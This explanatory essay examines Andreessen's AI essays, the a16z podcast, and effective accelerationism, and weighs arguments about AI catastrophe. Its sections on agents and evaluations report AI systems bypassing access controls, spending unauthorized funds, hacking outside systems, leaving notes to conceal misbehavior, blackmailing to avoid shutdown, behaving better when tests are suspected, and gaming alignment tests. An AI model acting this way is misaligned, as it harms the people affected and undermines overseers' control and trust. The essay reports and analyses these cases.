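# The ideas behind the Ben &amp; Marc Show: "Why AI Will Save the World" and the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

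## The two essays and the podcast

The American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published the essays *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023 and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that October. In the first he argues that companies should build AI as fast as they can and that the widespread fear of it is irrational. In the second he makes a similar case for technology in general. Both appeared on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, the investment firm he founded with Ben Horowitz. The two men also host a podcast, the Ben & Marc Show, on which they have argued for AI policies much like those in the essays.

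### The men and the firm

Andreessen started out as a programmer and co-created the web browser Mosaic at the University of Illinois. Mosaic became the foundation of Netscape, one of the first big internet companies. He and Horowitz founded a16z in 2009. Like other venture capital firms, it takes money from outside investors and buys stakes in young companies, hoping that a few will grow enormous.

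Andreessen is also known as an essayist. In *Why Software Is Eating the World* (2011) he predicted that software would upend one traditional business after another, and in *It's Time to Build* (April 2020) he complained that Western institutions had failed to prepare for the pandemic. People in the technology business still quote both, so an essay by him on AI was going to find readers.

He also had a financial stake in AI. TIME, citing the news site The Information, reported that a16z backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023. TIME put the investments in the hundreds of millions of dollars. One of the startups was OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

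The firm's stake in AI has grown a good deal since. In August 2026 it announced a $1.1 billion fund for chips, memory, data centers, robots and other hardware, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *a16z has raised $1.1bn to invest in the physical layer of AI*. Days later it enlarged its fund for more mature companies to $8.5 billion, according to HedgeCo's *Andreessen Horowitz Expanded Its Fifth Growth Fund to $8.5 Billion* (2026), which also mentions more than $15 billion of new money raised in January. Yang (2026), in *a16z 成立新基金*, a Chinese report that draws on TechCrunch, puts the total under the firm's management at over $90 billion. Some of that money goes into health care, defense and cryptocurrency, but a law that slowed AI companies down would still cost the firm money. Andreessen is open about the connection and ends the June essay by promising that he and his firm will back as many AI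 engineers as they can.

### What alarmed him in spring 2023

In late March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. It asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of AI for about two decades, replied in Time magazine that six months was far too short. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with governments willing to bomb a rogue data center to enforce it. At the start of May, the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of the methods behind current AI, had left Google and was warning about the technology's possible dangers. A week before Andreessen's essay came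 out, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it.

Andreessen links to much of this coverage in the essay: the Times reports on the pause letter and on Hinton, and Yudkowsky's article.

In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee and urged Congress to regulate AI, as Shin (2023) recalled in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, an article for Fortune. The United States had no general AI law at the time, and the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal. Altman's request must have been awkward for a16z, which had invested in OpenAI.

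Andreessen gave his reasons for writing the essay in *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, which Ben Thompson published in his technology newsletter, Stratechery, on June 29, 2023. Fortune's account, written the same day, takes his remarks from that interview. Thompson asked whom the essay was for and raised the cynical reading that Andreessen is an investor with investments to protect. Andreessen offered two reasons, neither of which dealt with his investments. One was a duty to explain AI. He said it is complicated and changes almost daily, and that the industry could not rely on outsiders to describe it well.

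The other was frustration with what he called a "hysterical freakout" that had reached Washington, Brussels and other capitals. He thought people could hold whatever opinions they liked, but the demands for new laws had reached a point where he "couldn't just let that continue". He compared the feeling to the spring of 2020, when he was moved to write *It's Time to Build* after New York City ran out of protective gear and asked people to drop off rain ponchos at hospitals. Later in the conversation he gave another reason for becoming more vocal. Some of the people giving the warnings had helped to invent the technology, and he thought the public was wrongly treating them as authorities on what it would do to society.

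The interview was friendly. Thompson said more than once that he mostly agreed with Andreessen, and he apologized to readers for not pushing harder. The interview is still useful because Andreessen explained his main reason for writing. He said he could have tolerated people being wrong about AI, but he wrote because they were about to get laws passed.

### The essays

*Why AI Will Save the World* came out on June 6, 2023. It is nearly 7,000 words of ordinary prose, with headings and dozens of links. Andreessen first describes AI's benefits, then addresses five fears: that AI will keveryone, ruin society, take all the jobs, create crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He rejects the first four and accepts the fifth, adds a danger of his own (that China will get ahead), and closes with a five-point plan. His main claim is that AI will not destroy the world and may save it,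 and that developing and spreading it is therefore a moral obligation.

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* followed on October 16. A wiki article about it, *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, gives its length as 5,200 words and counts about 108 statements in 15 parts. Many of the statements begin "We believe". Instead of notes, it lists more than fifty "patron saints", from Adam Smith and Friedrich Nietzsche to John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel. Its main claim is that technology is the only source of growth that never runs out, and that everything good depends on growth. AI takes up most of one part, on intelligence, and hardly appears elsewhere. Andreessen insists that the philosophy is not political and that its followers are not utopians. Meyer (2023) disagreed in a Fortune article the next day, headlined *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite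 his denials*.

Andreessen's view of the "singularity", a point at which machines outstrip all humans and the future becomes unpredictable, shifted between the two essays. In the June interview with Stratechery, he described the fear of AI as the dark version of this older utopian idea. He credited the inventor Ray Kurzweil with popularizing the hopeful version, but said he wanted neither and preferred to go a step at a time. The October manifesto named Kurzweil as one of its patron saints and called for deliberately speeding up technology to fulfill his "Law of Accelerating Returns", the idea that each advance makes the next one come faster. A few parts later, the manifesto still professes modest, step-by-step change. These two positions are hard to reconcile, so when quoting "the essays" as a single doctrine, it helps to specify which one is meant.

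### The podcast

The Ben & Marc Show had no episodes yet when the first essay came out. Andreessen discussed the essay with Martin Casado, another partner at a16z, on the firm's main podcast, now called The a16z Show. The firm posted the conversation on June 16, 2023, as *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*.

The episode list on a16z's page for *The Ben & Marc Show* begins on August 2, 2023, with a conversation about the film *Oppenheimer* and communism, followed by an episode on the future of Hollywood. The third episode, *Why It's Time to Be A Techno-Optimist* (2023), came out on October 21, five days after the manifesto. In it, Horowitz and Andreessen discussed the manifesto's vision of growth and abundance. Four days later, the firm put a conversation about the manifesto, based on questions from X users, on its main podcast too, as *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto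 with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023). The manifesto was therefore a topic of the show almost from the start, while "Why AI Will Save the World" is linked to the show more loosely, through Andreessen himself.

After that the show went well beyond AI. Not counting one duplicate, a16z lists 31 episodes up to November 26, 2025, and they cover universities, cryptocurrency, the birth of the web browser, policing in Las Vegas and how to start a company. Three of the four episodes with politics or policy in their titles came out in 2024, the year the firm also published its Little Tech Agenda, a political program for startups. The April episode was about politics and the future of technology, the July one compared Trump and Biden on tech policy, and the one on November 5, election day, was about AI policy. An episode a week later was about what Trump's victory would mean for startups. None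 of the nine episodes from 2025 has AI policy in its title, though one from July, on new media and the collapse of trust, has politics in its title. The 2025 episodes are mostly about the venture business, founders, the media and defense.

As of June 2026, the list still ended in November 2025, but the hosts' conversations were continuing under another name. StationLM, a site that catalogs podcasts, lists "Ben & Marc: Why Everything Is About to Get 10x Bigger," from January 15, 2026, as an episode of The a16z Show. Horowitz returned to AI policy without Andreessen in July 2026, discussing the push to restrict AI models that anyone can download in *Ben Horowitz: The Fight Over Open Source AI* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026).

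The firm also reissued Horowitz and Andreessen's 2023 talk about the manifesto on January 1, 2026, and Andreessen's 2023 conversation with Casado four days later. The original page for the Casado conversation promised an explanation of why the free market should decide the future of AI. The new summary describes open markets shaping that future "rather than regulation". The recording was two and a half years old by then, and someone at the firm evidently thought the summary should now emphasize regulation.

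### Some words and who uses them

*Existential risk* from AI is the risk that AI kills humanity or permanently ruins humanity's future. People could survive, for example, but lose all say over what happens to them. In the June essay, Andreessen addresses only the risk of AI killing humanity, under the heading "Will AI Kill Us All?"

*Alignment* usually means the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply to the June essay from another venture capital firm, uses the word in this sense and connects it with what might happen if AI far surpassed human intelligence. Andreessen writes that people who fear AI will kill everyone called their subject "AI safety", and that "AI alignment" is a newer label for worries about hate speech and misinformation. He is wrong, because researchers who worried about extinction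 had called their own work alignment for years. One of the links he supplies at this point leads to a page about aligning AI with human values on the website of the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the pause letter. When he attacks alignment, he is attacking the policing of what chatbots may say, and he doesn't address the technical problem of getting a powerful system to do what its makers want.

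*Doomer* is a common, unflattering name for someone who thinks AI may cause a catastrophe. In the June essay, Andreessen applies it more broadly, to people who fear extinction, people who fear harmful speech, and people who think automation destroys jobs. *Decel*, short for "decelerationist", is a hostile name for someone who wants to slow AI development down. Neither essay uses that word or the phrase "effective accelerationism", the name of an online movement, begun in 2022, that wants technology sped up without central restraint. However, the manifesto lists two of the movement's best-known accounts among its patron saints.

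| Term | *Why AI Will Save the World* | *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* |
|---|---|---|
| "moral panic" | yes, as a description of the fear of AI | no |
| "doomer" | yes, repeatedly | no |
| "existential risk" | yes | yes, as one name for a "demoralization campaign" |
| "alignment" | yes, for the control of AI speech | no |
| "deceleration" | no | yes, twice: as a cause of deaths and as an enemy |
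| "accelerationism" | no | yes, as something to believe in |
| "decel" | no | no |
| "effective accelerationism" | no | no |

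## Is fear of AI catastrophe a moral panic?

In the June essay, Andreessen calls the fear of AI a moral panic, a social contagion that inflates a possibly legitimate concern into hysteria. He gives four arguments for seeing the fear of extinction this way. Earlier technologies set off similar alarms, and the world survived. AI is code, without the drives that evolution gave animals, so it makes no sense to imagine it deciding to kill us. The people who are afraid can't say what would prove them wrong, and they behave like a cult that expects the end of the world.

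He also concedes that many new technologies did lead to bad outcomes, and that a panic doesn't show that there is nothing to be concerned about. If so, calling the fear of AI a panic doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous. A panic is fear out of proportion to the danger, so judging whether fear is a panic requires an estimate of the danger.

### The record of past panics

Andreessen's examples are electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet. He refers readers to the Pessimists Archive, a project that documents past alarm about new inventions. This is a decent but limited argument. If people have repeatedly predicted that inventions would bring ruin, and were wrong, the next such prediction deserves some suspicion and needs better evidence than a feeling of dread.

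A collection of pessimists who look foolish today is a biased sample, and it will make pessimism itself look foolish. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated a copy of the essay, asks in the margin whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a technology, and where those people are in the archive. He names none, but they are easy to find. In 1925 the physician Alice Hamilton and the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that leaded gasoline would poison the public, and Americans went on burning it for decades. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole in it in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut the gases back. Because governments acted, people can now mistake the ozone warning for a false alarm.

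The record of past warnings is even less useful for judging warnings of human extinction. If one had come true, nobody would be alive to look back on it, so every generation that checks will find only false alarms.

Andreessen adds that this isn't even the first panic about AI, and links to an article about the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Wiener is an awkward example for him. In 1960 Wiener warned that people might give a machine a purpose, be unable to step in once it was running, and discover too late that the purpose wasn't quite what they wanted. Alignment researchers work on a similar problem today. The machines Wiener had in mind hardly existed then, so it is too soon to call his warning a false alarm.

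### Does AI have to want anything?

Andreessen thinks the fear of AI rests on a category error, which means treating a thing as a kind of thing it isn't. Animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution primed them to. AI, he argues, is math, code and computers that people build, own and control. He says it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He has a point about much of the popular fear, which does imagine AI as a predator or tyrant, even though engineers don't set out to make chatbots want power.

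But the researchers' argument for the risk needs neither life nor malice. It goes roughly like this:

1. Developers train a system by rewarding results, and it comes to choose actions that produce results of that kind.
2. What the training rewarded may differ from what the developers meant.
3. Many different objectives call for the same intermediate steps, such as getting more access or money, or avoiding a shutdown before the job is done.
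4. A very capable system with a slightly wrong objective would therefore take steps that people want to stop, and would work around the people trying to stop it.

Any of these steps could fail. Training might produce loose habits that never add up to a stable objective, or people might catch the problem while it is still small. Those are real disagreements, and comparing AI to a toaster doesn't help settle them. "AI doesn't want" may well be true if it means that AI has no feelings, but the argument doesn't assume that it has any. A chess program plays winning moves without longing to win. If the claim is instead that AI doesn't act toward outcomes, people can check it by observing how AI behaves.

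The essay switches between the two meanings. Early on, Andreessen promises every child a tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate". A few pages later, he says AI is only code and wants nothing. Jacobs calls this a bait and switch, and correctly predicts that readers will get no explanation of how a machine could have every human virtue and no human vice. A charitable reader could take "compassionate" to describe how the tutor behaves, but a system can be deceitful or ruthless in the same sense, without feeling anything. Jacobs agrees with Andreessen's conclusion, and sees no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone, but he thinks the essay gives no reason for it.

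The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, also replying to the June essay, disputed the claim that people control AI. He pointed out that the scientists who built the Chernobyl reactor did not want it to melt down, and that AI could become more powerful than any human. It is hard to answer Patel by saying that Andreessen promises only tools that augment people, because in the essay AI does "much better" whatever people now do with their own intelligence, and Andreessen is willing to imagine machines replacing all existing human labor.

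Andreessen doesn't address this problem, because to him "alignment" means policing speech. Jacobs doubts that the people who fear AI overlap much with those who want speech codes, and gives Yudkowsky as an example of someone who fears AI but doesn't want speech codes. AI companies still use "alignment" in its technical sense, and in 2026 they have reported a good deal of misalignment.

### What AI agents have done

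In 2023 the dispute was mostly about hypothetical AI systems. Since then companies have built agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, browsing websites and running programs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then set up a public page for its agents' misbehavior, which listed 19 cases by mid-October, according to the Fortune article *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI typically found or disclosed them months later.

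In one case that OpenAI marked as critical, an internal model doing a research task tried to get data from a government website, which blocked its request. The model bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed records. The ethics of doing this came up several times in its written reasoning, but it went ahead. In another case, a model under test came across a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and spent money from it to finish its task, having reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Forlini also quotes Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, who suspects that in the Hugging Face case the automated graders used in training had rewarded cheating they did not detect, which made more cheating likely.

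These models got around obstacles to complete their tasks, which doesn't require them to be alive or to hate anyone. This is the risk argument on a small scale, and Bengio's explanation is its first two steps. But nothing in these cases looks like an attempt to hurt people, and Andreessen could fairly say that a stolen download is a long way from extinction.

Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) describes a training run in which a model left notes for its own later work, declaring that it felt "no obligation to be subservient". This happened 27 times. Stories about rebellious machines are common in the text these models learn from, so a model can produce such language without any plan to rebel. Notes from another model are more worrying because they gave practical advice, such as being "transparent only if asked". OpenAI said these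 notes were meant to conceal mistakes or misbehavior.

OpenAI decides which cases to publish, and 19 cases mean little unless we know how many runs went fine. A search by its rival Anthropic gives some idea of scale. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as bad. So serious cases of this type seem to be very rare. But the scan would miss misbehavior that left no signs of internet access, and it relied on one AI to judge others. An AI judge can itself misbehave,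 as when one of OpenAI's automated graders tried to file fraudulent reports on October 6.

Experiments can measure how often a behavior occurs, which incident reports can't. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested 16 models from several developers. In the best-known setup, a model managing email at a fictional company reads that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use. In a variant, Claude blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test.

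Those models are old now and the setup was contrived, but the result is still a problem for the category-error argument. Language models did not evolve to fight for survival, but they learned from the writing of people who did, and they may have picked up the behavior from that writing.

The most useful single judgment on this question probably comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling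 out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect an increase in risk. The review was light, based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact the result, though it redacted nothing.

Andreessen's readers can take some comfort from the word "low", but it doesn't establish his reason for dismissing the danger. He argues that AI can't have goals, which would keep the danger at zero however capable the models become. If the danger is low because the models are still limited, it should rise as they improve, unless the safeguards improve too.

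### The cult charge

Andreessen writes more about the people who fear AI catastrophe than about their beliefs. He writes that "AI risk" has become a cult in the San Francisco Bay Area that has drawn in industry experts and rich donors, including Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder who later went to prison for fraud. He quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation that only the devout will survive, and inserts AI terms in brackets.

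This criticism has some merit. People who share friends and funders, and who talk mostly to one another about the end of the world, can talk each other into beliefs. Their agreement isn't independent evidence, so an outsider has good reason to discount it. But that doesn't refute any step in their argument, which Bengio or anyone else can assess without joining the group. As Jacobs bluntly puts it, shouting that someone is in a cult doesn't answer the question of whether AI will kill us. Point Nine, the venture firm that replied to the essay, shares all of Andreessen's hopes for AI but objected to his dismissing the risks and sorting the people who raised them into types.

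The charge is also hard to reconcile with METR's review. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, came out of alignment research, the community Andreessen is describing, and she put her name to the finding that the risk was low, which members of an apocalypse cult don't usually do.

Andreessen has a different explanation for people who warn about AI while building it. He suggests they are boasting, as John von Neumann thought Robert Oppenheimer was when he confessed his guilt over the atomic bomb. "Watch their actions, not their words", he advises. That was a fair test in 2023, when the heads of the leading labs signed a statement about extinction and kept building. Their actions have since changed a little. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after the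 recent incidents. Both companies are still building AI, so their actions still don't match their warnings, but a company in a race doesn't slow down just to sound important.

Andreessen also tells readers to discount the views of people who are paid to worry about AI. Jacobs points out that by the same rule readers should discount Andreessen's views, since he gets richer the more AI succeeds.

### What would prove the fear wrong?

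Andreessen makes his best argument when he asks what testable hypothesis underlies the fear of AI catastrophe, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that we were getting into a danger zone. In 2023, he was mostly right that these questions had not been answered.

Nobody can safely test the whole claim that AI could cause a catastrophe, because that would mean building the dangerous system. But people can test parts of it. One is whether trained systems take unauthorized steps toward an objective. If years of looking had turned up no such behavior, the case for fear would now be much weaker. Most measurement so far has focused on another part, whether AI systems are capable enough to do serious damage.

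One method is to set limits in advance. Anthropic's safety policy sets capability thresholds, for instance for models that could automate AI research or help create new biological and chemical weapons. The first matters because AI that speeds up its own development could advance faster than people can check it. Thresholds answer Andreessen's question about the danger zone in principle, but they have been unclear in practice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated versions of both, so the company bound by the thresholds can also change them. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. Days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that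 it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. A threshold is a weak warning if people are still arguing about it four months later, though it is more than anyone had in 2023.

METR's time horizons give a steadier measure. METR records how long skilled people take to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models try the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the best models managed about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would be roughly 270 hours a year later, or nearly seven working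 weeks. That forecast could easily turn out wrong, and later measurements would show it, so it is the kind of testable claim Andreessen asked for.

The measure works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks that called for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Anyone who treats the 27-hour figure as a general measure of intelligence will overestimate these systems.

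The tests can also be too easy to show a model's limits. In June METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR still judged the model unlikely to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

The larger gap is that a time horizon measures what a model can do, not what it will try to do. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Models may do well on alignment tests because training taught them to game the tests. Anthropic lists a related limitation of its own report, which is that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes. The blackmail experiment shows why this matters, because a model that behaves better when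 it suspects a test will look safer than it is.

Cotra takes the danger seriously but agrees with much of Andreessen's complaint. She says companies don't make claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify, and she wants them to publish their evidence so that outsiders can start to develop standards. The lack of a test, which Andreessen treated as grounds for dismissing the fear, equally undermines his own confidence. He doesn't say in the essay what a machine would have to do to convince him that it had goals.

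Andreessen's more recent argument is easier to test. In April 2026, he said on the Latent Space podcast that a world of 8 billion people is too messy to change as fast as utopians and doomers expect, according to the episode summary on a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026). He may well be right about how quickly hospitals and law firms will adopt AI. But his argument is less reassuring about the agents in OpenAI's reports, because many of them escaped during training and testing, before the public had access to the models.

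## The manifesto, effective accelerationism and the case against slowing down

Andreessen answers fears about AI one at a time in the June essay. In the manifesto he attacks the idea of slowing down, arguing that slowing technology does harm and that slowing AI kills people.

Andreessen considers growth the source of everything good. He argues that when a society stops growing, its people turn on one another, because they can then get richer only at others' expense. In his account, growth comes from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because rich countries are losing population and resources have limits, he concludes that only technology can keep growth going forever.

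Markets then steer the technology. Andreessen relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that knowledge of what people want and what things cost is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, so no planner can collect it, but prices reflect it. Technology and markets together form what Andreessen calls the "techno-capital machine", in which goods get cheaper, people spend the savings on new things, and entrepreneurs hire workers to make them. The machine runs on intelligence and energy. He wants to place the two in a feedback loop and drive them "to infinity", until physical goods are as cheap as pencils and the world can support 50 billion people.

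Few economists would dispute that technology drives long-run growth. Andreessen's argument about markets is weaker. He writes that both sides benefit from an exchange or it doesn't happen, which is roughly true of the buyer and the seller but leaves out everyone else. Drivers and oil companies both gained from leaded gasoline, but the fumes harmed children. His answer is that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology created. The ozone layer's recovery partly supports him. Chemists found substitutes for the harmful gases, but companies switched because governments set deadlines. His answer also assumes that people will still be alive to fix the problem, which is the point in dispute with AI.

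Andreessen doesn't argue that point in the manifesto. "Existential risk" appears there only as the first of a dozen names for a six-decade "demoralization campaign", along with sustainability, tech ethics and risk management. He offers an explanation of why people believe in the risk but doesn't address whether they are right. He says that his enemies are bad ideas, "not bad people". But he also attributes to "our elites" a wish for "more suffering and death", and his accusation of murder is hard to read as aimed only at ideas.

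### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter. A user called Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The movement's name is a play on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts AI among the most serious dangers.

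The founders explained their reasoning that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start with the physicist Jeremy England's idea that when energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more of that energy and give it off as waste heat. In their view, life is one result of this tendency, and intelligence is a faster version of it. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism, which moves resources to the most useful of them, as a form of intelligence.

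The founders base their case against regulation on biology. The geneticist Ronald Fisher showed that natural selection improves a population faster when its members differ more in fitness. The founders conclude that a civilization also needs variety to adapt, and that regulators suppress that variety. They therefore argue that people should have faith in the process and speed it toward a "technocapital singularity", in line with the "will of the universe".

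The physics can't support that conclusion. England's idea is a hypothesis about how some physical systems behave, and Fisher's theorem is about genes. Even if both applied to economies, they would describe what tends to happen, not whether it is good. A reader made this point under the founders' post by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back. A contributor to an Effective Altruism Forum thread, *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, reports that e/acc supporters answer this objection by saying it is pointless to fight the universe. If that were true, regulators couldn't fight it either, and no movement would be needed to stop them.

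Andreessen borrows openly from e/acc. In the manifesto he professes "accelerationism" and names @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, another of the movement's founders, as patron saints. By then he had put "e/acc" in his Twitter profile. Some of his ideas also match e/acc's. He calls the market economy "a form of intelligence" and lists "embracing variance" among his values. He leaves e/acc's thermodynamics out of the manifesto but came to it later. According to its summary, the podcast conversation *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025) includes a discussion of e/acc's "thermodynamic roots".

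Andreessen credits the phrase "techno-capital machine" to Nick Land, a British philosopher who wrote about accelerating capitalism in the 1990s. Land imagined a much darker outcome. In his 1994 essay *Meltdown*, technology and capital merge into a runaway process, and "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". Philosophy for Life's *Accelerationism, amphetamine philosophy, and the Death Trip* describes Land's version as a death wish, a desire to replace human consciousness with the machine.

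Andreessen adopts Land's idea of a techno-capital machine but expects a different outcome for humans. "It serves us", he writes, and he calls it perhaps the most pro-human thing there is. The e/acc founders are closer to Land. They profess no particular allegiance to biological life, and some of them, including Beff Jezos, call themselves post-humanists who expect intelligence to move into other materials in order to reach the stars. They aren't worried that these successors might be "zombies" without consciousness, because they think conscious minds would outcompete unconscious ones. They offer no evidence for this, and if they are wrong, the future they hope for could contain no conscious beings.

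Andreessen doesn't explain why the machine would go on serving people. Markets serve whoever has money to spend, and at present that means people and the organizations they run. If people could no longer earn much and machines controlled most of the resources, the competition he praises would start serving someone else. In *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), Xenogothic, who writes about the older accelerationism, dismisses e/acc as neoliberal market optimism rebranded for the age of AI. That description fits the manifesto well but is unfair to the *Notes*, which are much stranger.

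Andreessen and Horowitz also never mention e/acc or Land in the 67-minute reissue of their discussion of the manifesto that October. When a listener asks about the Law of Accelerating Returns, Andreessen explains it without any physics. He says new ideas come from combining old ones, so the more ideas there are, the faster they multiply, and he cites the economists Paul Romer and Julian Simon for this.

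### The debt to Marinetti

Another patron saint, the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, was more controversial. In the 1909 manifesto that launched the Futurist movement, he wrote that poetry must be a violent assault on unknown forces, to make them bow before man. Andreessen repeats the passage with "technology" in place of "poetry" and attributes it only to "a manifesto of a different time and place". Ten years later, Marinetti co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto, as the wiki article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* points out. A blogger at timboucher.ca, who had read the Futurist text the night before, noticed the similarity at once.

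Marinetti's manifesto also glorified war. Andreessen didn't borrow that part, and he lists authoritarianism among his enemies. On the October episode he wondered whether he wanted more projects like the Manhattan Project if they required a more militarized society. So the borrowing doesn't make him a fascist, but it was a strange choice for an essay meant to win people over, and readers who know the history can reasonably object to seeing Marinetti called a saint. Andreessen didn't address that objection on the episode. He said that most of the attacks had been on him rather than his ideas, and that he aspired to "a better class of critic".

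### Is slowing AI a form of murder?

Andreessen writes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths that AI would have prevented, and he calls these deaths "a form of murder". Pethokoukis, in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, called this an obvious truth and asked him to defend it. Andreessen answered with an idea from the economist Frédéric Bastiat, that people notice what happens and overlook what would have happened otherwise. Andreessen considers these unseen deaths as serious as shooting somebody.

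His best example of how too much caution can kill is nuclear power. American regulators approved almost no new reactors for decades, and utilities burned coal instead. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution, so more reactors would presumably have prevented more. People who die from such pollution never learn that caution about nuclear power contributed to their deaths.

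But a reactor accident has a limited death toll, and the people who fear AI are worried about everyone dying. As a rough example, suppose that a year's delay leads to one million deaths, and that going ahead without the delay raises the chance of AI killing all eight billion people by 0.0125 percentage points, or 1 in 8,000. The expected deaths are then equal, because one in 8,000 of eight billion is one million. If the risk rises by more than that, going ahead kills more people on average than waiting.

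A million is only an illustration, but the claim has the same problem with more generous figures. About 60 million people die each year of all causes. Even if AI could have saved all of them, a rise of 0.75 percentage points in the risk would cancel the gain. Andreessen's argument therefore works only if haste adds a tiny amount of risk, and nobody can measure the risk that precisely, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest.

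The sum doesn't justify every delay, because a delay helps only if it reduces the risk. If nobody does useful safety work during the year, or a more careless developer catches up, the million people could die with no reduction in risk. AI might also reduce other dangers, such as pandemics. These are good arguments against a badly designed pause, and Andreessen could have made them without equating delay with murder.

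He also applies his rule to only one side. Pixel Envy's *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* (2023) complains that he counts deaths from delay but doesn't use the same language for deaths from a lack of oversight. Meyer, in Fortune, asked about the lives that AI might end, and whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in science and medicine. The pause letter would have left existing medical AI alone. That doesn't fully answer Andreessen, because doctors and scientists also use general-purpose models, which a pause would hold back.

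His rule resembles one of the foundations of effective altruism. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that letting distant strangers die, when we could easily save them, is about as wrong as letting a child drown in front of us, and concluded that the rich should give away much of their money. The accelerationists draw a conclusion more comfortable for the rich. Mother Jones quotes Beff Jezos calling charity a waste and recommending investment in startups, alongside Andreessen's claim that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic". He bases this on an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create. The estimate is a good reason to welcome innovation in general, but an average across past inventions can't show that a particular new one is safe.

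### Jobs and wages

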